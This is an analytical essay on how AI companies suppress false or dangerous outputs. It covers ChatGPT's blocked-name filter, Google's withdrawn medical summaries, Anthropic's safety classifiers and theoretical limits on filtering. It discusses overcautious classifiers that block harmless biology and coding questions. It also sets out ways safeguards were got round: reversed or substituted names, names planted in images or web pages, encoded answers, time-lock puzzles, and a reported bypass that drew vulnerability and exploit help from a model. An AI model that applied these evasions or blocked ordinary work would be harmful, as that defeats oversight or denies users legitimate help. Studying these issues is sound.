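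Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised publicly and called the results "unacceptable", as Deseret News (2025) reported. The two sides settled after four months, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026). As a result, no court established how Meta had removed the name or why the voice feature was different.

Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025, and the case is still going. He first complained in December 2023 about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. PPC Land reported that a Google spokesman said in response to the suit that it mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had "addressed in 2023". However, the 22 outputs in the suit all date from August to October 2025, after Starbuck had sent two letters to Google's legal department. They include allegations of rape, a conviction for assault and a shooting.

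In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She accepted the allegations as true only for the purpose of the motion, and Google had assumed for the same purpose that an AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 users who received false statements about him comes from Google's AI, which he himself says generates false claims. Google does not contend that the 22 outputs are true.

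The suits illustrate what is wrong with putting all the liability on users. Under Masnick's rule, the person who posted the first screenshot would be liable and Meta would not, although Meta AI was allegedly giving similar answers to Starbuck's colleagues in private. The suits also suggest why companies use blocks. A public figure suing for defamation in the United States has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company that has received a letter identifying a false claim will find it harder to deny knowing about it. From then on, its lawyers' most urgent concern is presumably to prevent the next output, which a block does sooner than anything else and publishing a correction doesn't do at all.

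### What a maker is able to correct

The main reply to the critics is that no developer knows how to reliably make the repair they want. A language model has no equivalent of a database entry that can be found and corrected, and changing its weights can alter its answers to seemingly unrelated questions.

The training data is also hard to search by person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint from the Netherlands by someone who wanted to know what OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data has no index linking text to individuals. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, and found no instance of the complainant's, but such a search would miss other passages about the same person. It offered to filter the complainant's verified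 data out of future training runs. The complainant had earlier been dissatisfied with how hard it was to get access to the data, but did not answer the regulator's last letter, and the regulator closed the case. Such filtering could help a person whose real address is in the training data, but it would not help Holmen if the murders do not appear in any source.

European law has accepted suppression before. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain links from the results for a person's name on the European versions of its search engine. The court did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues consider output suppression the closest AI equivalent to removing those links. They expect regulators to ask whether a company's efforts were reasonable, judging partly by how hard the suppressed information is to extract.

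The precedent gives OpenAI only limited support. Google removes particular links and leaves the other results for that name in place, whereas ChatGPT's filter blocked everything about the person. The case was also about erasure, while noyb's complaints are about accuracy. And if regulators test how easily the information can still be extracted, a filter that covers the app but not the API, or text but not speech, would do badly.

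A block is still valuable to the person affected. If Tarrick has a job interview next week, a block today helps him regardless of what is in the weights, while a training change next spring would come too late. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell and one of Bogen's co-authors, told Fortune that preventing false statements of this kind is "an honestly difficult problem". He noted that Meta had attempted some fixes and that Starbuck's complaint was that they hadn't worked. It would be unreasonable to condemn a company for using the only quick remedy it has, but it is fair to ask the company to apply that remedy to every product that runs the model and to tell the person what it has done.

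Holmen's case also suggests that makers have options besides blocking a name and retraining. After he complained to OpenAI, it released a new model and had ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person. noyb reports that ChatGPT has since stopped calling him a murderer. OpenAI didn't have to find the false story in the weights for this to happen, and users get an answer where a name filter would give them an error. Since the model and the search feature changed together, it isn't clear which accounts for the change. Search would also be less dependable for someone like Tarrick if the web has nothing on him, or if another company's product runs the same model with search turned off.

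## Blocking a name: what the filter stops and whom it hits

In early 2023 ChatGPT was generating false claims that Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower in a bribery scandal involving Australia's central bank. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT accuses Trump supporting law professor of sexually harassing students* reported that he threatened to sue unless OpenAI corrected the claim. According to Ars Technica, he gave the company 28 days, and the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

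The filter users later encountered was much broader. By the middle of the year, ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever the name "Brian Hood" came up, whether the sentence was true or false.

### Six names that ended the chat

Few people noticed the filter for more than a year. In late November 2024, Reddit users began asking why the name "David Mayer" ended their ChatGPT sessions. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* then reported the same error for Jonathan Turley and for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance. Other users added David Faber, a CNBC presenter, and Guido Scorza, bringing the total to six names, including Hood's.

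Typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt, even midway through a conversation, brought up the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. The API was unaffected, so anyone testing the model there would have missed the filter.

OpenAI lifted the block on Mayer within days, telling the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name". The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) reported that the tool had flagged it for privacy protection. On December 4, *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported that the other five names still produced the error.

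The latest published test seems to be from April 25, 2025. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT about Turley several times and got the error each time. It is unclear whether any of the five names is still blocked in 2026.

### What is known about the reasons

Ars Technica claimed in a headline to know why the names stopped ChatGPT. Techdirt called that claim false and said the article offered little beyond existing speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood, that it existed to stop ChatGPT from making up information about people, and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting.

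Two weeks later Zittrain published OpenAI's explanation in The Atlantic, in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). The company told him that the filter was a patch from early 2023, which roughly fits Edwards's date. It said the filter blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person. OpenAI would not discuss any individual case except Zittrain's. Edwards therefore seems to have been right about the filter's purpose, but as Techdirt said, nobody had established why most of the names were blocked.

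Zittrain had never complained, which also counts against Ars Technica's guess that the other names were on the list because of complaints. OpenAI spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023, and the checker saw enough false material about him to add his name. A complaint didn't guarantee a block either. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but Ars Technica found that his name caused no error.

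| Name | What is established | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter the false claims | That his was the first name on the list |
| Jonathan Turley | ChatGPT invented a harassment claim about him, and he wrote about it | That OpenAI blocked his name for this reason |
| Jonathan Zittrain | OpenAI told him that it added his name after a spot-check | Which false claims the checker saw |
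| David Faber | ChatGPT would not produce his name | Any reason at all: Techdirt suggests a privacy request, Turley a false story |
| Guido Scorza | He publicised his requests about his personal data | That the block was OpenAI's response |
| David Mayer | A tool flagged the name by mistake | Which David Mayer the tool had picked up, if any |

MRC Free Speech America suspected political bias, because ChatGPT readily discussed Nina Jankowicz, a former Biden administration official and an opponent of Turley's. Politics doesn't explain the list well, because the blocked names also included a Harvard professor who had no quarrel with OpenAI and an Australian mayor.

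### How an exact match works

A string filter compares characters and does nothing else. Suppose the maker puts "Owen Tarrick" on the list, and the model is partway through an answer about the bookkeeper from the earlier example:

1. The model produces the fragment "Owen". The software adds it to the answer, searches the answer for every string on the list, finds none, and sends the fragment to the screen.
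2. The model produces " Tar". The answer now contains "Owen Tar", which is not on the list either, so this fragment also reaches the screen.
3. The model produces "rick". The search finds "Owen Tarrick", and the software stops the response.

The user is left looking at "Owen Tar" because a filter of this kind can't recognise the name until the last letter arrives, and most of it is already on display by then. The software could avoid this by holding back the most recent eleven characters, one fewer than the name has, until it was clear that they weren't the start of a match.

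ChatGPT's timing was less regular than in this example. Zittrain once saw it stop just before his name, and another time a couple of syllables into the name. This suggests that the check ran alongside the display and sometimes lagged behind it. According to Zittrain, the usual guess is that making every answer wait for safety checks would slow the product down, even though most answers are harmless.

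The tests also indicate where the filter sat. When users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, the error still appeared, although the prompt did not contain the listed string. Zittrain could trigger it with a question to which his name was the answer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* describes the filter as blocking prompts, but these results point to a check on the output. (OpenAI may have checked prompts as well.)

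Small changes to the name got around the filter. ChatGPT would write about Zittrain if the text included his middle initial, or if the user asked it to replace his name with "banana". The filter had suppressed one spelling of his name without changing what the model could write about him.

A filter can mask a matched word and leave the rest of the answer readable instead of ending the conversation. *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's early model GPT-2, replaced profanities with asterisks. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) examines the game's list of 114 words and notes that "goddamned" is missing. If ChatGPT had masked names instead of ending the chat, someone who shared a blocked name would have been annoyed but could have kept working.

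### True sentences with the name, false ones without it

OpenAI had agreed to filter out false statements about Hood, but a list of names can't do that. As in the Tarrick example, the filter stops true sentences that contain the name, such as "Brian Hood exposed a bribery scandal", and misses the false claim in an answer that refers to him only as "the mayor of Hepburn Shire".

A narrower pattern might block Hood's name only when it appears near the word "bribery". That would allow harmless sentences about his work as mayor, but it would also block the correction he wanted, because an accurate account of what he did has to mention bribery. Requiring the word "prison" as well would help somewhat, but the filter would miss a false claim that Hood "served time" and could block a true statement that he had never been to prison.

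A name filter can block far more harmless answers than false ones. Suppose a chatbot would write 1,000 answers about a man, and 950 would name him. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 would repeat a false accusation, 18 of them with his name. A filter on his name would stop those 18, or 90% of the false answers, along with 932 harmless ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the blocked answers would have contained the accusation.

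The 90% matters most to the man, and the share of harmless answers among the blocked ones matters more to everyone else. That share rises as the model improves. If a later model made the accusation in only two of the answers that name him, instead of 18, the filter would still block all 950.

*PerceptFence* (2026) describes an experimental system for AI assistants that can view a user's screen. One of its safeguards checks the assistant's answers against fixed strings and patterns before the user sees them. When the developers ran this safeguard alone, it blocked all output on the sensitive test cases, including what the assistant should have been able to say. They therefore treat string matching as a backstop behind other controls.

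### Namesakes, class lists and planted names

David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had trouble with name matching long before ChatGPT. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. According to The New York Times, the professor's family said the mix-up disrupted his travel, froze payments and blocked academic correspondence until his death in 2023, at 94. OpenAI would not say whether ChatGPT's block on the name was related to him. Without an explanation, people speculated about the reason, and 404 Media counted five threads on Reddit's conspiracy forum, many of them about an heir to the Rothschild banking family. Ars Technica found no evidence linking the heir to the block.

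A block on a common name affects many people who have no connection with the incident. If 1,000 people share a name and 40% of them use the chatbot, a block for one complainant directly affects about 400 users, at most one of whom asked for it. They run into the block when they paste in a CV or ask for help with an email they have signed.

The block also affects people who need to write a namesake's name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list with a David Mayer on it and gets an error. If each of the 1,000 namesakes has 20 teachers, colleagues or relatives who would put the name into a chat, and 40% of those use the chatbot, the block affects up to 8,000 more users. The 20 is a guess, and some people would be counted more than once, but the block could easily affect more of these users than namesakes.

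These totals depend almost entirely on how common the name is. Few other people are probably called Jonathan Zittrain, while Ars Technica guesses that hundreds or thousands are called David Mayer. A developer can check how common a name is before blocking it. The mistaken block on "David Mayer" suggests that OpenAI either had no such check or had one that failed.

The filter also made some web pages unreadable to ChatGPT. Ars Technica expected ChatGPT's web search to fail on any page that led the chatbot to repeat a listed name, including Ars Technica's own article about the filter. A site owner could add a listed name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

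The same weakness lets outsiders interrupt other people's sessions. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that a listed name hidden in an image could make ChatGPT stop, and the user might not know why. Nobody has reported serious damage from this, and a halted chat is usually just a nuisance. An interruption would matter more in a product that runs long tasks unattended. A filter that masked the name and let the response continue would remove most of the incentive to interrupt sessions this way.

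Most of these losses are small compared with a false claim that a man went to prison. The teacher can sort the list by hand, and a namesake can use another chatbot. Blocking a rare name is reasonable, at least while the model keeps making the accusation, but blocking a common one is hard to defend. The people affected have no say in the decision, and they can't tell from the error message that their name is the cause.

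### Google's liver-test searches

A developer can avoid most of this collateral harm by blocking something longer and more specific than a name, but slightly reworded versions then get past the filter, as seems to have happened to Google in January 2026.

Google's AI Overviews are summaries generated by a language model and shown above the ordinary search results. The Guardian found that some of them gave misleading medical information. When users asked for the normal range of liver blood tests, the summary listed figures without accounting for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality (Storyboard18, *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*, 2026). A person with an abnormal result could have concluded that they were healthy.

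Google then removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews...* (2026) reports that both searches still had no summary two days after the Guardian reported the removal. Other health searches still had summaries. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that the removal covered only specific phrases.

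IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that the Guardian also found slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary. People phrase medical questions in many ways, so blocking two phrasings protects only some of the people asking the same question.

Google has not explained how it removed the summaries, so it may not have used a literal list of phrases. A summary shown for a reworded search may also be better than the one Google withdrew. The company said that it doesn't comment on individual removals and concentrates on broad improvements, which could fix the summaries for reworded searches without anyone listing those searches. Still, the removal itself had no effect on the reworded searches that the Guardian tried.

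The name filter blocks a great deal of harmless text because its string is short. The Google removals target long phrases, so they harm almost nobody but miss variations of those phrases.

### Experiments on exact matching

Most research on exact-match filters concerns text that models have memorised from their training data, because researchers can compare outputs with a fixed original. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every word-for-word match of a set length. Before the model added each fragment of text, the filter checked whether it would complete a sequence of that length from the training data. If so, the model had to use a different fragment.

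The filter stopped all exact copying of sequences on its list, but the models still produced close copies, even when nobody was attacking the filter. When the filter blocked the exact next fragment, a model often substituted a near-equivalent, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a different punctuation mark, and then continued the memorised passage.

Ippolito and colleagues also tested GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. The filter blocked a well-known piece of code from an old video game when they prompted for it directly, but not when they gave the variables French names. Using a looser measure of similarity, the researchers counted up to twice as much memorised text as with exact matching, though they caution that the measure can overcount and undercount.

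Later work measures the gap more precisely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, calculate how likely a model is to continue a passage with the original text or with something within a few edits of it. They gave Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, some lines from *The Great Gatsby*. The probability that it would continue with the exact original was 0.1431, or about one in seven. Two near-copies had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of getting one of the three was:

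0.1431 + 0.1477 + 0.0671 = 0.3579

A filter that blocked only the exact continuation would still leave a probability of at least 0.2148, more than one attempt in five, that the model produces a near-copy. The most likely continuation was a near-copy. A filter that matched shorter stretches of the original would catch more near-copies, but Ippolito and colleagues point out that if the stretches are too short, it also blocks common phrases.

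Cooper and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a more recent model, on passages from Wikipedia, counting a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing it. When only exact copies counted, 1.42% of passages were extractable. Including near-copies raised this to 2.57%, so the exact measure missed about 45% of the extractable passages. The true figure may be higher, because their method gives a lower bound.

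Exact matching would probably do even worse on false accusations, which have no original wording for the model to reproduce. Names rarely vary, which is presumably why OpenAI blocked names rather than sentences.

The alternatives might not have been gentler. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared several ways to stop a model from reproducing blocklisted books and news articles, and found that none did well on every measure. They also tested whether the model could still answer questions about the facts in those texts, much as a chatbot should still be able to discuss Hood accurately. Exact matching and a system prompt each reduced copying but did not eliminate it. Unlearning, which changes the weights, also reduced copying but significantly damaged the model's knowledge of the facts. Steering the model away from the blocklisted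 text as it wrote was effective, but slowed the model down and risked making it less useful.

### Counts that would settle the argument

The dispute over name filters depends largely on two numbers that OpenAI has not published. One is the share of stopped sessions that are harmless. OpenAI could estimate this by taking a sample of stopped sessions, letting the model finish each answer out of the user's sight, and having a person check it for false claims. The results would need to be separate for each name, since an average would hide differences between names such as Zittrain and Mayer.

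The other number is how often the harm recurs when the question is reworded. Testers could ask a few hundred questions that describe Hood by his office or his part in the scandal instead of by name, and count the answers that call him a criminal. Google could try a few hundred rewordings of the liver-test question and have a doctor judge the summaries that appear.

If most of the stopped sessions were harmless and the accusation still appeared in answers to questions that left out the name, OpenAI would have little reason to keep the block. If the accusation almost never appeared in those answers but the model still made it regularly in the ones the filter stopped, a block on a rare name would be easy to justify. The tests might also show that the current model no longer makes the accusation at all, in which case the filter would be stopping only harmless answers.

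## Tightening a classifier: how narrow can the rule be?

Unlike a name filter, a safety classifier may be able to tell an accusation from its correction. Its developers can therefore try to block a much narrower category, such as instructions for purifying a nerve agent, while allowing a lesson on how nerve agents affect the body. How precisely the classifier does this depends on its rules, its training examples and the score at which it blocks.

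### From written rules to a threshold

The best-documented method is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). It starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the classifier should block help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production, but allow lists of common medications and explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

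They turn the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on each topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software expands this collection by translating and paraphrasing the examples and disguising them with known jailbreaks. The researchers also add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.
3. They train another language model, often a smaller one than the chatbot's, on the labelled examples. It learns to score each text for how likely it is to be harmful. While the chatbot writes an answer, the score updates with every fragment.
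4. They set a threshold. When a score exceeds it, the software blocks the request or stops the answer.

The developer who sets a classifier's threshold decides how many harmless requests they are willing to block. Sharma and colleagues first fixed limits on false positives, for example at most half a percentage point more refusals in a set of multi-turn conversations. They then tried different pairs of thresholds for requests and answers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

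Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires better rules, more varied training examples or a larger classifier. An early prototype, tuned for security, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then wrote a much longer list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. On the same weapons topics, the improved version had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% and let fewer of the recorded attacks through. Those attacks came from people trying to beat the prototype, so the security comparison probably favours the improved version.

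### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block a safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores cybersecurity requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones usually score above 70. The maker sets it to block requests that score above 40. An attacker who disguises a dangerous request might lower its score from 75 to 55, and the classifier would still block it. Someone who disguises a harmless question about software flaws might lower its score from 45 to 25 and bypass the safeguard, but the answer would do no harm.

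The margin makes a small bypass less dangerous, but it also blocks honest questions that score between 40 and 70. Anthropic made the margin for Claude Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch and expected this to frustrate users. Anthropic distinguishes bypasses that reach only into the margin, or slightly beyond it, from "narrow harmful" ones that unlock a specific dangerous task and "universal" ones that unlock a whole class of them.

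### Amazon's report and the June update

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has stricter safeguards than Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model and which the company reserved for a small group of trusted partners. Classifiers screened for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When one fired, the software sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside bug-hunting programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

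Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Friday, June 12, that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull Fable 5 and had not been told earlier of a national security threat.

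The administration feared that hostile actors could get past the guardrails, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research report, which Anthropic had shared with her. When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it had briefed, but outsiders with the report could repeat the comparison with other models.

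Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the exposed behaviour, although it considered that behaviour routine defensive work. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision.

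The 99% figure is good evidence that the patch stops the technique in Amazon's report, but much weaker evidence about the next attacker, who will probably change the technique. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, retrained classifiers worked somewhat less well on altered attacks than on the originals, and Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of this attack. CAISI's verdict doesn't measure the effect of the update, since it also covers the earlier safeguards.

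The fallback also limits what the patch can achieve. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's tests. Someone repeating the tasks in the report may therefore get much the same help, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block them. The patch would matter more if the technique could unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic says it exposed none. On Anthropic's account, then, the update added little security and made the product worse for programmers. Its clearest benefit was presumably helping to end an outage that affected every user.

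Leaving a minor bypass alone would have cost programmers nothing, but a company needs some agreed way to justify that choice. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
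- how easily someone else could obtain it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. If such a scale had been in place in June, the company would have had a better case for leaving the classifier unchanged, though the government might still have disagreed.

By September Anthropic had relaxed part of the June block. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, states that the model will let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. The change suggests that the block covered work Anthropic was soon willing to allow. It doesn't prove that the block was a mistake, because a company can reasonably be stricter during a dispute with its government.

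The same document reports a wider safety margin than before and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because Anthropic defines a false positive there as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests it deliberately blocks as part of the margin. In August the company had also applied the term to harmless requests inside the margin. A developer that switches between these definitions could block more harmless requests and still report fewer false positives. The comparison also uses Fable 5 at launch, before the June update, so it doesn't show how much of the extra blocking of coding requests remained.

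### The biology classifier

Anthropic added Fable 5's biology classifier as a precaution rather than in response to an incident. It believed the model could help someone develop a biological weapon and had not yet worked out a finer rule, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a finer rule would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

A narrow rule is hard to write because good and bad uses can involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that sees only a question about one step has little evidence of which use the person intends.

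On launch day, Anthropic conceded to Fortune (2026) that its safeguards might block some benign requests at first, and complaints came early. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, about Fable 5 switching to another model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the first release too restrictive.

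A small anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put numbers on the problem. The tester took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight academic subjects and sent them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
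| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. In the tester's setup, a block returned an error message with no fallback answer, which could halt a longer automated task.

This is weak evidence because the test is anonymous, records a single moment, and uses only 15 questions per subject. A result of 0 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in five. The tester stresses that high-school biology fared worse than virology, but if the classifier treated both subjects alike, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about one time in ten. The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose and can't be applied to ordinary traffic. Anthropic had announced that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, so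 the test mainly confirms that the classifier was working as planned, though it also illustrates how broad the plan was.

On August 7 Anthropic replaced this classifier with one trained on a new constitution, which describes permitted uses in detail and draws on advice from experts inside and outside the company. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly go through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks.

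The 85% drop in fallbacks includes both harmless requests that are no longer blocked and any risky requests that the classifier now misses. Suppose that 10 of every 100 earlier fallbacks were for risky requests that the classifier ought to catch. After the update, 15 fallbacks remain. If they include all 10 risky requests, the update has cut harmless blocks from 90 to 5 without letting any of the risky requests through. If they include only 4, harmless blocks have fallen from 90 to 11, and 6 risky requests now reach Fable 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate.

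The two updates used the same method to move the boundary in opposite directions, and Anthropic's announcements of them leave similar gaps:

| | Cybersecurity update, June 30 | Biology update, August 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A reported bypass | A deliberately broad rule at launch |
| Effect on the boundary | Blocks more | Blocks less |
| Published result | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
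| Harmless requests: missing figure | How many more coding requests it flags | How many of the remaining fallbacks are harmless |
| Harmful requests: missing figure | How often altered versions of the technique succeed | How many risky requests get through, before and after |

The August update is the better evidence that a classifier can become much narrower without any change to the chatbot's model. It started from an extremely broad rule, however, so the first large improvement was probably the easiest. (Anthropic also tried making one Fable 5 safeguard invisible to users, and explained, in a statement quoted by Willison, that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly; it abandoned the secrecy in June.)

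### A thousand false alarms for ten harmful requests

Even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

Harmful requests caught: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

Harmless requests flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of flagged requests that are harmful: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

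About 99 of every 100 people whom the classifier stops have done nothing wrong. Catching the last 1% of harmful requests would barely change this, because it would add only a tenth of a request. The false-positive rate matters far more:

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms per million requests | False alarms for each harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1,000 |
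| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 100 |
| 0.05% | 500 | About 50 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 1 |

Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers refuse roughly one query in 2,000, which is close to the third row. One reason, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, is that the system works in two stages. In an earlier version of this design, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a more accurate classifier. Only the second could refuse, so the first could be oversensitive without users noticing. But the weapons classifiers cover a narrow set of topics, so their error rate can't be carried over to Fable 5's much broader rules.

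Most people would accept a hundred false alarms for each harmful request caught if that request would help someone build a weapon and each false alarm meant that a student got an answer from a slightly weaker model. They would be much less likely to accept the same ratio for an overly flattering reply. The case for tightening a rule also depends on what the change adds. An update that raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12% would block about 200 more harmless requests per million, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on how many harmful requests the old version had missed.

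The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. If all 1,000 false alarms fell on 10,000 biology questions, the classifier would block one biology question in ten while its overall false-alarm rate stayed at 0.1%, so a biology teacher and a novelist could reasonably have opposite opinions of it.

Published rates can also use different units. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 counts sessions, and a long session gives the classifier many chances to fire. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per request and errors are independent, about 4.9% of sessions with 50 requests will contain at least one false alarm. So "under 5% of sessions" and "0.1% of requests" can describe the same performance. The session figure also includes correct detections.

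### Why no filter is perfect

Some theoretical results rule out a perfect filter for certain kinds of harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two arguments in *LLM Censorship*, the first of which is about programs. A filter that blocks all malicious code and no other code would need a general method for determining whether any program's behaviour belongs to a forbidden category. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, shows that no such method exists. Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but they cite decades of difficulty in detecting malware as a sign that the problem is also hard in practice.

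Their second argument is about codes. A user can ask the model to encode its answer, and the encoded text is as harmful as the original to anyone who can decode it. For any forbidden text and any innocent one, such as a weather report, some code turns the first into the second. If the filter can't determine which codes the user knows, it can't rule out that the weather report is a forbidden text in code. The same is true of every other text, so a filter that requires certainty has to block everything or nothing.

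In practice the attacker has to choose a code without knowing what the answer will be, and the model has to apply it correctly while doing difficult work. Two such attacks tested in *Constitutional Classifiers++* cut the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way can therefore end up with a much less competent assistant. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

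Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can hide a harmful request from a filter that uses less computation than the model it guards. Filters have to use less, or they would hardly be practical. The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that nobody can open it without doing a set amount of computation. The attacker seals the request inside a prompt. The model has enough computing time to open it, but the filter doesn't and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The researchers also prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, even if those filters use more computing time than the model.

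Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these proofs show that no efficient filter works for some models, but they don't show that Fable 5 or ChatGPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that their example is contrived, but reply that weaknesses have moved from theory to practice before. In 2016 thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. Ball and colleagues' main conclusion concerns filters with no access to the model's internals. It doesn't cover Anthropic's newer classifiers, which rely partly on the model's activations, though that doesn't guarantee that those classifiers work.

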